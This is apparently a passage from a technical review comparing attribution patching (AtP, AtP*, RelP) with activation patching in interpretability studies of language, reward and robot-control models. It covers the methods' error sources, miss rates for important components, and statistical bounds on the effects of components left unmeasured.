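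This error can be large with GELU, the activation function in GPT-2 and Pythia. Moving a neuron's input from −2 to 1 raises its output by 0.89, but the slope of GELU at −2 is −0.085, so a linear estimate from there gives a fall of 0.26. Patching the neuron's output instead avoids this error, because AtP then uses the actual rise of 0.89 and estimates only how the rest of the model responds to it. Researchers can rank neurons this way without extra compute.

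Zhang and Wang also tested the pre-activation values of 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M. The error was 33% when the output score was a raw logit, even though only the activation function and the final layer normalisation make the path from these neurons to the logit non-linear. It was 39% for the logit difference and 41% for the log probability.

These results fit poorly with Zhang and Wang's conclusion that most of AtP's error comes from the response of the rest of the network and not from the curve at the patched component. They base this partly on an attempt to correct the estimates for neurons with ½f″(z)δ², where f″(z) is the curvature of the activation function at the neuron's input z, which produced errors above 750%. But the formula, as written, leaves out how strongly the neuron's output affects the score. It therefore measures a change in the neuron's output, not in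 the score, and its failure is weak evidence about where the error comes from. For neurons before the activation function, the curve of that function appears to be the main source of error. Residual streams and layer outputs have no activation function of their own, so their errors must come from later processing.

AtP's estimate for the MLP layer output has an error of 46%, even though the output is a weighted sum of neurons after the activation function and the estimate is the sum of AtP's estimates for those neurons. The neurons' errors probably compound when they all change together. Suppose n neurons make equal changes that push the score the same way and curve it equally. The total estimate is n times the estimate for one neuron, but the leading error is n² times as large because every pair of neurons contributes to it, so the relative error is n times as large. Real neurons partly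 cancel, so the relative error grows much more slowly. The 46% figure also comes from one model, and Zhang and Wang did not report neurons separately for it. Nanda got good results for MLP outputs after the first layer, but with a name swap in GPT-2 small, which is probably a smaller change than a random token.

### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues proposed relevance patching (RelP) as a replacement for AtP that handles these curves better. It multiplies the activation difference by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method of tracing a network's output back through its layers. RelP takes the same amount of compute as AtP.

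In GPT-2 and Pythia, RelP differs from AtP in only two steps of the backward pass. It treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant. It also writes the activation function's output as the input multiplied by a factor, and treats that factor as a constant. Linear layers and attention keep their ordinary gradients. For Qwen2 and Gemma-2, whose MLP layers multiply pairs of values, RelP also halves the signal through each multiplication to avoid counting it twice.

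In the two-number example, holding the divisor at 1 gives a slope of 5. The estimate for the whole stream is then 5 × 1.2 = 6, which is exact because the clean and corrupted streams have the same length. For the head that supplies a tenth of the change, the estimate is 0.60, which is further from the true effect of 0.43 than AtP's estimate of 0.38. RelP's coefficient is not the true slope, so AtP should be more accurate for small enough patches. This may be one reason RelP improves on AtP less for attention outputs than for MLP outputs and residual streams.

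Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the logit difference as the score in their IOI experiment. The table gives each method's Pearson correlation with activation patching, rounded to two decimal places.

| Model | MLP outputs: AtP | RelP | Residual stream: AtP | RelP | Attention outputs: AtP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
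| GPT-2 large | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

RelP has a higher correlation than AtP in 23 of the 24 comparisons, all except attention outputs in GPT-2 small. For MLP outputs, the average correlation across the eight models rises from 0.48 with AtP to 0.93 with RelP. In the five GPT-2 and Pythia models, RelP changes only how layer normalisation and the activation function are handled, so those two steps must account for most of AtP's poor correlation on MLP outputs.

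AtP's correlation of 0.006 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 large may reflect failure on only some MLP layers, since a few extreme points can ruin a Pearson correlation. The first MLP layer is a likely source of such points. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' heat maps show AtP doing noticeably worse than RelP on that layer in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and Pythia-410M. They do not report the correlation without the first layer, which would show how much of the failure that layer causes.

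The table also gives some evidence that agreement declines with model size. In each of the three families with more than one model, AtP's correlation is lower in the largest model than in the smallest for all three component types. Some of these declines are tiny, and GPT-2 medium has a higher correlation on MLP outputs than the other two GPT-2 models. Both methods have low correlations in Qwen2-7B, the largest model. RelP keeps the ordinary gradient through attention, so attention may be part of the remaining problem there. Size alone can't be the cause, since Pinier and colleagues found a much higher correlation for heads in a model ten times as large, although only at the final token.

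### Sparse autoencoder features

Researchers increasingly study features instead of heads or neurons, because single neurons are often hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a much larger set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. The part of the activation that the sum misses is called the SAE error.

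Zhang and Wang tested AtP on SAE features of GPT-2 small's residual stream at the inputs to layers 5 and 9, using 50 IOI prompts. At each layer, the SAE turns the stream's 768 numbers into 24,576 possible features. They kept only the features whose true effects were above a tiny threshold, about 2,500 per layer. The Pearson correlation between AtP and activation patching was 0.9999 at layer 5 and 0.9996 at layer 9. The average absolute error was about 14 times as large at layer 9, which they attribute to more features having large effects in later layers.

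This contrasts with the 42% median error for whole residual streams in the same model, as one would expect if the size of the patch matters, since each feature makes up only part of the stream. But the two figures measure different things. A Pearson correlation ignores scale, and a few features with large effects can dominate it. Zhang and Wang give no rank correlation or top-k overlap for features, so their test does not show how reliably AtP would shortlist them.

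In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) checked a much wider range of features in a smaller model. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of all six layers of Pythia-70M. Their task was subject–verb agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the model must choose between "do" and "does". They compared AtP with activation patching on 30 inputs and present the results as scatter plots, with a separate point for each feature or SAE error at each token position. They don't give a correlation coefficient.

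Marks and colleagues found that AtP was generally accurate but underestimated true effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. They got much more accurate estimates for these components by averaging gradients at ten points between the clean and patched activations, so they used that method in their main experiments. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues later applied RelP to the same features, but tested the resulting circuits rather than how well RelP agreed with activation patching on individual features.

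The two feature studies do not conflict, because Zhang and Wang did not test the early layers where Marks and colleagues found the errors. Both Nanda and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also saw AtP do badly on the whole first MLP layer, so splitting an activation into features does not seem to remove the problem there. Zhang and Wang's data on heads in GPT-2 small also suggest that early layers are harder for AtP. They estimated how fast the curvature changes along the path of each patch, and found a median of 0.065 in the first layer, 0.001 to 0.002 in the middle layers and 0.0001 in the last. Gemma-2-2B showed no such decline, so early layers may not be harder in every model.

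### Robot-control models

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, published in October 2026, compared the two methods in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In each model, a large component processes the images and text, and a smaller transformer, the action expert, generates the movements. The action expert starts from random noise and predicts how to adjust it towards a suitable sequence of actions.

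The study patched layers of the action expert immediately after the attention output and before the MLP. It describes these patches as interventions on the residual stream, but says the aim was to isolate each layer's attention output. The corrupted inputs kept the images and changed only the instruction. Some instructions used synonyms or more general words (such as "fruit" for "apple"), some reversed directions ("left" for "right"), some named objects that were not in the scene, and some were empty. The output score was the model's training loss, which measures how far its prediction is from a recorded demonstration. The inputs came from 10,000 randomly chosen moments in recordings of ten tasks. The study ran activation patching on only some of the layers.

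For GR00T N1.7, the Pearson correlation between AtP and activation patching was 0.95 and the Spearman correlation was 0.97. For π0.5, they were 0.09 and 0.10, neither statistically significant. The p-values imply that the correlations used about 98 points for GR00T and 63 for π0.5. Those counts would fit 14 and 9 layers, each tested with seven kinds of instruction change (counting nouns and verbs separately for synonyms and general words). If the 63 points were independent, the 95% confidence interval for π0.5's Spearman correlation would run from about −0.15 to 0.34. The points are not fully independent, because the same layers recur, but the result is still hard to reconcile with agreement nearly as close as GR00T's.

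Reversed directions caused the largest disagreements in π0.5. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, AtP predicted effects of 0.0002 to 0.0013, while activation patching measured roughly −0.05 to −0.35. Because the score is a loss, a negative effect means that restoring the clean activation brought the prediction closer to the demonstration. AtP got the sign wrong and underestimated the size of the effect by a factor of at least about 40. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the Spearman correlation from 0.10 to 0.25, but it was still not significant (p = 0.07). The Pearson correlation stayed at about 0.1.

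The study suggests that reversing a direction may push these layers past a threshold or into saturation, which the slope at the starting point does not capture. It also found that AtP underestimated most layers in π0.5, especially early ones, and suggests that errors build up as a patch passes through more layers. It mainly concludes that AtP's reliability depends on the model and that researchers shouldn't assume it carries over to a new architecture.

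The results support that conclusion, but they don't show what makes π0.5 difficult for AtP. In π0.5, the action expert shares attention with the larger part of the model, while GR00T takes in image and text information through separate attention layers. The models also differ in size and training, and the study did not test any of these differences separately. Both action experts are transformers, so AtP won't necessarily work on a model just because its architecture is broadly similar to one where it does. Running activation patching on a sample of layers, as this study did, is a direct way to check.

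### Studies that use "attribution" in another sense

Some papers use "attribution" to mean a component's direct contribution to the output, which differs from an AtP score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, reports weak and negative correlations between this kind of attribution and activation patching in two reward models, which score responses according to human preferences. Nadaf did not test AtP, so these correlations don't show how well AtP agrees with activation patching.

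A reward model computes its score by multiplying the final residual stream by a fixed set of weights. The final stream is the sum of all the layers' outputs, so Nadaf can split the score into one term per layer by multiplying each output by the same weights. Each term leaves out the layer's indirect effect on the score through later layers. AtP includes those indirect effects because its gradient passes back through every later layer.

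The difference matters most for early layers. In one example from Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter model, the last three MLP layers had the largest direct contributions, but the first two MLP layers and the first attention layer had the largest patching effects. The outputs of those early layers feed into everything that follows. Nadaf compared 64 attention and MLP layers on a single pair of responses for each of three qualities: helpfulness, correctness and safety. The Spearman correlations between direct contribution and patching effect ranged from −0.45 to −0.07 in Skywork-Reward, averaging −0.26. In the other model, ArmoRM, they ranged from −0.28 to 0.13, averaging −0.03.

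Nadaf explains the small patching effects of the late MLP layers by redundancy, since other parts of the model can compensate when one layer changes. Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP layer, because no layer follows it. Swapping a layer's output between the two responses can also change little when the layer makes a large direct contribution to the scores of both. AtP would give such a layer a low score too, because it multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two activations.

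## Counting the important components that are missed

Correlations and average errors don't show how many important components AtP leaves off a researcher's shortlist. Checking the shortlist with activation patching reveals false alarms after a few measurements, but it doesn't reveal the components that were left off. If an important component is 5,000th on AtP's list, the researcher must measure 4,999 others before reaching it, and will probably stop long before then. Kramár and colleagues measured how far down the list the important components are, and Zhang and Wang report what share of the top attention heads AtP finds.

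### The first systematic test

Kramár and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison of AtP with other fast substitutes for activation patching. They used Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters, and patched each component at a single token position. In the MLP layers, a component was one neuron, taken after its activation function. Each attention head had four components: its query, key, value (the information it can copy to other positions) and output.

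Three of the tests each used a single pair of prompts. In the city test, the clean prompt gives the city as Barcelona and the model must name the country, while the replacement activations come from the same prompt with Beijing. In the IOI test, Michael gives a drink to Jessica, and the replacements come from a sentence in which Ashley gives the drink to Michael. The random test pairs two unrelated passages of ordinary text. Of the other two tests, one averaged effects over 120 IOI pairs built from six names, and the other averaged them over 100 pairs in which the model must choose between "a" and "an" before a noun.

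Even these short prompts have many components. Pythia-12B has 36 layers, each with 40 heads and 20,480 neurons. The IOI sentence has 15 input tokens, which gives 86,400 attention components, and the city prompt has 7, which gives about 5.2 million neurons. Every activation before the first difference between the two prompts is the same in both, so the true effects and the AtP scores are exactly zero there. This is the case for 10 of the 15 positions in the IOI sentence.

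### The cost of finding the largest effects

Kramár and colleagues judged each method by the number of forward passes it takes to find and measure the K components with the largest true effects. The researcher computes the estimates, then patches components one at a time in descending order of estimated effect until the top K are all among those measured. The cost is

cost(K) = E + R(K)

where E is the cost of the estimates, in forward passes, and R(K) is the estimated rank of whichever top-K component is lowest on the list. In the earlier six-component example, R(2) is 5, because B was fifth on AtP's list. An oracle that already knew the correct order would need only K forward passes, one for each component, so no method can do better than that.

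The measure describes how far a researcher would have to go, but a researcher using AtP can't use it to decide when to stop, because computing it requires knowing the true effect of every component. Kramár and colleagues offer a separate statistical diagnostic for estimating an upper limit on the size of unmeasured effects.

They compared AtP with four alternatives:

- Iterative patching measures the components one by one in random order.
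- Blocks patches fixed groups of components together, then measures the members of the groups with the largest effects.
- Hierarchical works the same way, but with small groups nested inside larger ones.
- Subsampling patches many random subsets, each with about 1% or 3% of the components. It estimates a component's effect as the average effect of the subsets that include it minus the average effect of those that don't.

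Finding the K largest effects by testing N components in random order takes K(N + 1)/(K + 1) measurements on average. For the attention components in the IOI sentence, that is about 43,000 forward passes to find the largest effect and about 79,000 to find the ten largest. The three grouping methods were faster, but they assume that the effect of patching a group is roughly the sum of its members' separate effects.

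AtP clearly outperformed all four alternatives. If anything, the comparison favoured the grouping methods, because Kramár and colleagues chose settings such as the block size by minimising the same cost that they reported, whereas AtP has no settings to tune. AtP was only somewhat less effective on the random pair, so its success does not seem to depend on prompts that differ in one carefully chosen respect. It also did well on the two sets of many pairs, where Kramár and colleagues compared it with subsampling and a better version of iterative patching.

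R(K) depends on the worst-ranked component in the top K, so one bad miss can greatly increase the number of measurements needed. Suppose AtP ranks 99 of the 100 most important components in its first 150 places and the last one in place 20,000. Finding all 100 takes 20,000 measurements, but finding 90 takes at most 150. Kramár and colleagues saw this pattern in Pythia-12B on the city and IOI pairs. When they required only 90% of the top K, they found that the misses were a small minority of the important components. The pattern also appeared with AtP*, their improved version of AtP, so the fixes reduced the problem without removing it.

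### Two causes of misses

Kramár and colleagues trace the misses to saturated attention and to cancelling effects.

When an attention weight is close to 0 or 1 on the clean prompt, its slope is almost zero, as in the earlier sigmoid example, so AtP can badly underestimate the effect of the query or key used to compute it.

A component can also affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these two effects can nearly cancel. A small error in AtP's estimate of either effect can then make the estimated total far smaller than the true one.

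The query-key fix deals with saturation by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and using the gradient only for the steps after them. In the earlier example of a weight that fell from 0.99 to 0.50, the fix would use the actual fall of 0.49 instead of the 0.033 that AtP predicted. Correcting every query and key in the model takes less compute than two forward passes.

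GradDrop addresses cancellation by running one backward pass per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose a component in a 36-layer model has a direct effect of 10 and an effect of −9 through one later layer, so its true effect is 1. If AtP estimates the second effect as −9.9, its total is only 0.1. Blocking that later layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 34 gives 0.1. GradDrop divides the sum by 35, one less than the number of layers, to get a score of 0.38. This is still too low, but it is nearly four times AtP's score, so the component moves up the list.

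AtP* combines the two fixes, the query-key fix and GradDrop. In the city test on Pythia-12B, plain AtP ranked many important attention components far too low, especially queries and keys. Patching many of these components changed the attention weights substantially, as saturation would predict. AtP* missed fewer important components, mostly because of the query-key fix.

For neurons, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst misses in the same test. To check whether cancellation had caused these misses, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. The ratios were 5.4 and 12.2 for two of the three worst misses that GradDrop corrected, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. Later layers must therefore have undone most of those two neurons' direct effects. The third neuron had no direct effect, so cancellation between a direct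 and an indirect effect can't explain that miss, although two indirect effects might have cancelled each other.

### When GradDrop is not worth its cost

GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the researcher reuses intermediate results. For Pythia-12B, this takes as much compute as 37 to 72 forward passes, which is negligible if the researcher plans to measure a thousand components but several times the compute needed to measure ten. Kramár and colleagues summarise each method by averaging its compute relative to the oracle's over all values of K, with weights that make K from 1 to 10 count about as much as K from 100 to 1,000. GradDrop's fixed compute can make AtP* score worse on this average than AtP with the query-key fix alone, even where GradDrop finds extra components.

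GradDrop helps less when results are averaged over many prompt pairs. Cancellation tends to depend on the pair, so a component that AtP misses on one pair often gets a reasonable score on others. GradDrop also requires extra backward passes on every pair. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend AtP* for single pairs and, for many pairs, the query-key fix alone for attention components and plain AtP for neurons.

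Later results also suggest that GradDrop adds little for some neurons. Zhang and colleagues ranked the neurons in three layers of Gemma-2-9B by AtP*, measured the top 256 in each layer, and kept AtP's estimates for the rest. On IOI, the remaining error was 1.286% of the total effect, compared with 1.292% for plain AtP with about the same number of measurements, and AtP* took a third longer. On factual completion, the errors were 1.721% and 1.725%, and AtP* took twice as long. These errors cover all the neurons in a layer, so GradDrop could have found one or two important neurons that AtP missed without changing the errors much.

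Zhang and Wang also tested AtP* in Pythia-410M, where it lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads and from 35.2% to 33.8% for neurons before the activation function. But they wrote their own version, and they describe its GradDrop step as suppressing gradients from components whose "activation region" changes. Kramár and colleagues describe a different, layer-by-layer procedure, so these results are weak evidence of how well the original method works.

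Another limit of AtP* is that, in an additional test on IOI, it did notably worse when the true effects came from denoising instead of noising. Kramár and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation for this.

### Miss rates for attention heads

Kramár and colleagues report compute requirements and plots of ranks, but not a single false-negative rate or how common false alarms are. Zhang and Wang's top-k overlaps do give miss rates (100% minus the overlap), though for whole attention heads instead of the smaller components above. AtP misses 12% of the top five heads for GPT-2 small on IOI (88% overlap), 54% for Llama-3.1-8B on factual completion (46% overlap) and 69% for Pythia-410M on factual completion (31% overlap).

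Zhang and Wang do not say whether they computed the overlaps separately for each prompt, but the numbers imply that they did, as with the 47% for Gemma-2-2B discussed earlier. All four of their IOI values are multiples of 0.4%, as expected from averaging over 50 prompts, which have 250 top-five places. The 31.3% for Pythia-410M matches 86 of the 275 places for 55 prompts.

The next table compares these single-prompt miss rates with the miss rates after averaging each head's scores over prompts. The latter rates come from the NDCG scores, using the same assumption about gains as before.

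| Task | Model | Top 5 missed, single prompts | Top 5 missed, averaged scores | Top 10 missed, single prompts | Top 10 missed, averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 12% | 0% | 7% | 0% or 20% |
| IOI | Pythia-410M | 18% | 0% | 30% | 10% |
| IOI | Gemma-2-2B | 13% | 20% | 12% | 0% |
| IOI | Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 40% | 14% | 10% |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 31% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
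| Greater-Than | Pythia-410M | 26% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Factual | Pythia-410M | 69% | – | 70% | – |
| Factual | Gemma-2-2B | 53% | 0% | 51% | 30% |
| Factual | Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | – | 60% | – |

On a typical factual prompt in Pythia-410M, AtP's top five heads leave out between three and four of the five most important heads. This is still far better than chance, since five heads picked at random from the model's 384 would include, on average, only 1.3% of the five most important.

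Averaging removes most of the misses on Greater-Than, and all of the top-five misses on factual completion in Gemma-2-2B. It helps less on IOI, where the top-five miss rate is higher after averaging in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The increase in Gemma could come from one borderline head, since each head changes the top-five miss rate by 20 percentage points. The tasks may differ because IOI prompts all follow similar templates, so AtP makes the same errors on each one. A random token probably causes different errors on each prompt, and these are more likely to average out.

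Averaging also changes which components count as important. Kramár and colleagues found a few components with a real effect on only one clean prompt, such as those that respond to a particular name. These components have a small average effect over many prompts, so they drop out of the reference set and no longer count as misses. A researcher who wants to explain one output needs the single-prompt rates, which are mostly worse.

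### One missed head in GPT-2 small

The last column of the table has two values for GPT-2 small on IOI because Zhang and Wang's results conflict. Their main overlap table gives a top-10 overlap of 93%, averaged over single prompts, but their case study of the same model and task gives 80%. In the case study, they appear to have ranked the heads only once, using scores averaged over 50 prompts, so AtP found 8 of the top 10. The overlaps for the top 15, 20 and 26 fit this reading, since 93%, 95% and 96% correspond to 14 of 15, 19 of 20 and 25 of 26. The 0% in the table comes from the NDCG score, which, as noted earlier, does not fit the case study.

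Head 11 in layer 4, described earlier, accounts for most of the misses in the case study. It ranks 7th by true effect (0.765) but 27th by AtP's estimate (0.174). It is therefore missing from AtP's top 10, 15, 20 and 26, and it is the only miss in the last three. The other head missing from the top 10 must rank between 11th and 15th by AtP.

These ranks are enough to work out the cost of finding every top head, apart from the small cost of running AtP itself.

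| Heads wanted (k) | Found in AtP's top k | Miss rate | Measurements to find all k | Cost relative to oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 20% | 27 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 14 | 7% | 27 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 19 | 5% | 27 | 1.35 |
| 26 | 25 | 4% | 27 | 1.04 |

Nine of the top ten heads take at most 15 measurements to find, and the tenth takes 27. The Pythia models show a larger version of this gap between 90% and 100% recall. The miss rate falls as k grows only because the same missed head makes up a smaller share of a longer list. In a model with 144 heads, 27 measurements still take little compute, but a component misranked by the same relative amount among millions of neurons would fall far outside any practical shortlist.

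The single-prompt overlap of 93.2% means that AtP missed 0.68 of the top ten heads per prompt on average, so it must have found all ten on at least 32% of prompts. On those prompts, head 11 in layer 4 was either in both the true top ten and AtP's top ten or in neither. If the two analyses used the same prompts, the head's large average effect may come mostly from prompts on which AtP severely underestimates it.

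Zhang and Wang suggest that AtP tends to underestimate heads with large activations, because swapping a name then produces a large patch. They also describe this head as a duplicate-token head, which detects repeated words, and say that its response to the swap makes the estimate poor. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, however, the head copies information to the following token. Later heads use this information to decide where to attend, so saturated attention in those heads could also cause the underestimate. The query-key fix would not help in that case, because it corrects only the attention weights computed directly from a patched query or key.

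### How the cut-off changes the miss rate

The miss rate can rise as k grows. Zhang and Wang's overlaps in a separate set of Greater-Than results imply that AtP missed 30% of the top 5 heads in GPT-2 small, 48% of the top 10 and 51% of the top 20. In Pythia-410M, the rates were 24%, 37% and 50%. In Pinier and colleagues' much larger Llama model, the miss rate was between 5% and 10% for the top 20, 50 and 150 heads.

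The spacing of the true effects influences both the miss rate and how much each miss matters. If the 8th to 14th largest effects are almost equal, tiny errors determine which of these heads enter AtP's top ten, so the miss rate is high even though the missed heads are hardly more important than the ones that replaced them. Missing a head with twice the effect of the next is serious, but it adds no more to the rate than missing one of these near-ties. Zhang and Wang don't report how close the missed heads were to the cut-off, so their high miss rates on factual completion could include many near-ties. However, they also found large errors on the top five heads for that task, which suggests that near-ties don't fully explain those rates.

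A researcher can avoid an arbitrary k by looking for every component whose effect exceeds some threshold, but the number of misses then depends on the threshold. If the same threshold is used for the AtP scores and the true effects, AtP misses head 11 in layer 4 at any threshold between 0.174 and 0.765. Above 0.765 the head no longer counts as important, and below 0.174 AtP selects it. Using a lower threshold for the AtP scores than for the true effects would catch more components like this one, but it would also produce more false alarms. To catch this head when the threshold for true effects is 0.765, the AtP threshold would have to be less than a quarter of that.

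Underestimating every component's effect by the same factor doesn't change the ranking. It therefore causes no misses with a top-k rule, but it can cause many with a fixed threshold.

Overlap also assumes that the shortlist is the same length as the list of important components. A researcher who measures more than k components will usually miss fewer of the top k. In Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly all of the ten largest effects in a layer by measuring the 256 neurons with the highest AtP scores (1.8% of the layer's 14,336). They also found that a set of measurements that reduces the average error more can miss more of the important components. In one IOI setting with Qwen3-8B, they measured the heads where they predicted AtP's errors would be largest. This lowered the average error by 11% compared with measuring the heads with the highest AtP scores, but the share of the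 top ten recovered fell from 99.2% to 97.0%.

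## Verifying the top scores and bounding what remains

A researcher who uses AtP because a model has too many components to measure can't look up what the shortlist leaves out. Kramár and colleagues suggest a procedure for this situation, which ends with a statistical limit on the size of any missed effect:

1. Score every component with AtP or AtP*.
2. Sort the components by the absolute size of their scores.
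3. Measure them by activation patching, one at a time from the top of the list.
4. Stop after K components.
5. Patch random subsets of components to test whether any unmeasured component could have a large effect.

### What verification leaves open

Verification exposes false alarms, but it gives little information about components further down the list, because their errors can be quite different. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MLP neurons in three models. They measured the neurons with the highest AtP scores, took the median error, and shifted the estimates for the unmeasured neurons by that amount. The shift raised the average error in eight of nine model–task combinations. In Gemma-2-9B, it almost doubled the error on IOI and on subject–verb agreement, but lowered it by 3% on factual completion.

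The right value of K also varies widely between tasks. Zhang and colleagues had to verify 32 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer of Gemma-2-9B to reduce the total error to 1% of the total effect for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for IOI and 5,664 for factual completion. They could count these because they had measured every neuron. A researcher who had verified 1,000 neurons per layer would have done far more work than necessary on the first task and too little on the other two, and could not have told which from the verified effects alone.

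### Testing the rest with random subsets

Step 5 uses the subsampling method that Kramár and colleagues also tested as an alternative to AtP. For each forward pass, the researcher picks a prompt pair, patches a random subset that includes each component with probability p (1% or 3% in their comparison), and records the change in the output score. The same set of passes provides data on all components.

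As in that comparison, the estimated effect of one component is

d = (mean change with the component) − (mean change without it)

and its standard error is

SE = √(s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of subsets with and without the component, and s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations of the changes in each group. With p at 1%, one group is about 99 times the size of the other. Kramár and colleagues use Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming that the groups have equal variances.

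Most significance tests start from the hypothesis that an effect is absent and look for evidence against it. Here the researcher wants evidence that no important component is missing, so the test starts from the opposite hypothesis, that the component's effect is at least θ in one direction or the other. The test statistic is

t = (θ − |d|) / SE

The p-value is the probability that a variable with Student's t-distribution exceeds t. It is the chance of getting an estimate at least this far below θ if the true effect were exactly θ. A small p-value is evidence that the effect is smaller than θ.

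Suppose that d is 0.02 and its standard error is 0.01, with enough samples for the t-distribution to be close to normal.

| Hypothesised effect θ | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 0.040 | 2.00 | 0.023 |
| 0.043 | 2.33 | 0.010 |
| 0.050 | 3.00 | 0.0013 |

The p-value reaches 0.01 at a θ of about 0.043, so the researcher can say with 99% confidence that the component's effect is below that value. The 90% limit is 0.033 and the 99.9% limit is 0.051. Smaller samples give higher limits, so if only ten subsets contained the component, the 99% limit would be about 0.048.

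### One bound for all the unmeasured components

Checking that every unmeasured component has an effect below θ could take 100,000 tests. Some of that many tests will usually give small p-values by chance, so the standard remedy is to require a much smaller p-value for each test. Kramár and colleagues avoid this stricter threshold by using the largest p-value as the p-value for the whole group.

This works because the researcher makes only one claim, and only if every test supports it. Suppose the claim is false because one component has an effect above θ. To make the false claim, the researcher must get a p-value below 0.01 for that component, which happens at most 1% of the time. The other 99,999 tests can only make the false claim less likely, since their p-values must also be below 0.01.

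To turn the test into a bound, the researcher finds the lowest θ at which the largest p-value is still below the target. This gives the same result as computing an upper limit for each component and taking the highest. The bound can show that a shortlist is complete. If it is 0.043 and 20 verified components have larger effects, then with 99% confidence no unmeasured component belongs in the top 20.

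Taking the highest limit loosens the bound, because the bound then depends on whichever component's effect is most overestimated by chance. Among 100,000 components with no effect, the largest estimate will typically be about 4.5 standard errors from zero. Adding 2.33 standard errors for 99% confidence gives a bound of 6.8 standard errors, or 0.068 if the standard error is 0.01. The method needs no correction for multiple tests, but ruling out more components still takes more samples.

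A researcher who gets a disappointing bound can measure the components with the highest limits, but should then draw new subsets before restating the bound for the rest. Suppose two components have effects above θ. In the original test, the researcher makes a false claim only if both get small p-values by chance. If the researcher measures and sets aside whichever one has a large p-value, a small p-value for the other is enough, so the chance of a false claim can rise to nearly twice the stated rate.

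The paper has two errors that matter for implementing the method. The appendix describes a search for the largest θ with a small enough p-value, but raising θ always lowers the p-value, so the search should be for the smallest θ, as in the main text. The pseudocode for the standard deviation also subtracts the squared mean from the sum of squares only once, instead of once per sample. When the mean is not zero, this makes the standard deviation too large and the bound looser than necessary.

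### What the bounds found and what they cost

Kramár and colleagues computed bounds on the effects of components that AtP* ranked outside the top 1,024, at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence, and plotted them against the number of samples. They had also measured the true effects, so they could check the bounds. On a single prompt pair, AtP* had missed a component with a large effect, and they found it reasonably early in the sampling. On a distribution of many pairs, AtP* had missed no component with a large effect, and the bounds kept falling as they added samples.

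On a distribution of prompt pairs, computing the bound also takes fewer forward passes than verifying every component. Verifying 1,024 components on all 120 of Kramár and colleagues' IOI pairs takes 122,880 forward passes, one for each component on each pair. Each random subset needs only one pass on one randomly chosen pair, so 10,000 samples take 10,000 patched passes, however many pairs there are. Kramár and colleagues report that the diagnostic took substantially less compute than verification in this setting. They recommend it when missing a component would be a serious problem, and think researchers can skip it otherwise.

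On a single pair, the number of samples needed depends mostly on how much the other components in the subsets disturb the score. If effects add, then

SE ≈ √(S / m)

where m is the number of samples and S is the sum of the squared effects of all the other components that might be in a subset. The probability p drops out. Raising it puts each component into more subsets, but also fills those subsets with more of the other components, and the two changes cancel.

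S probably comes mainly from the few components with large effects, most of which the researcher has already verified. Suppose S is 1 over all components but 0.04 over the unmeasured ones, and that there are 100,000 unmeasured components with no real misses among them. If the subsets can include verified components, lowering the 99% bound to 0.02 takes about 116,000 samples, which takes more compute than measuring all 100,000 individually. Leaving the verified components out of the subsets reduces this to about 4,600 samples.

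In their introduction, Kramár and colleagues describe patching random subsets of the components that remain after AtP has removed the most important ones, but their pseudocode draws subsets from all components. The example suggests that the first version is much better for this purpose.

### When components interact

The bound is only as good as the assumption that effects roughly add up. Kramár and colleagues work out what happens if each pair of components also has a joint effect, positive or negative, on top of their separate effects. The average estimate for a component is then

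true effect + p × (sum of its joint effects with all other components)

More samples don't reduce this bias. Suppose a missed component has an effect of 0.05 and a joint effect of −0.001 with each of 5,000 others. These joint effects add up to −5, so with p at 1% the bias is −0.05. The average estimate is then zero, and with enough samples the researcher would confidently rule out an effect that exists. The backup heads in GPT-2 small show that components in real models interact.

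A small p reduces the bias, and Kramár and colleagues found that values above 3% were consistently worse for finding important components. But even 1% is 864 of the 86,400 attention components in their IOI sentence, about 288 of them at positions where the two prompts can produce different activations. For neurons on the city prompt, 1% is about 52,000. A researcher could check for bias by sampling at both 1% and 3%. If components interact only in pairs, the bias is three times as large at 3%, so subtracting half the difference (the 3% estimate minus the 1% estimate) from the 1% estimate removes it.

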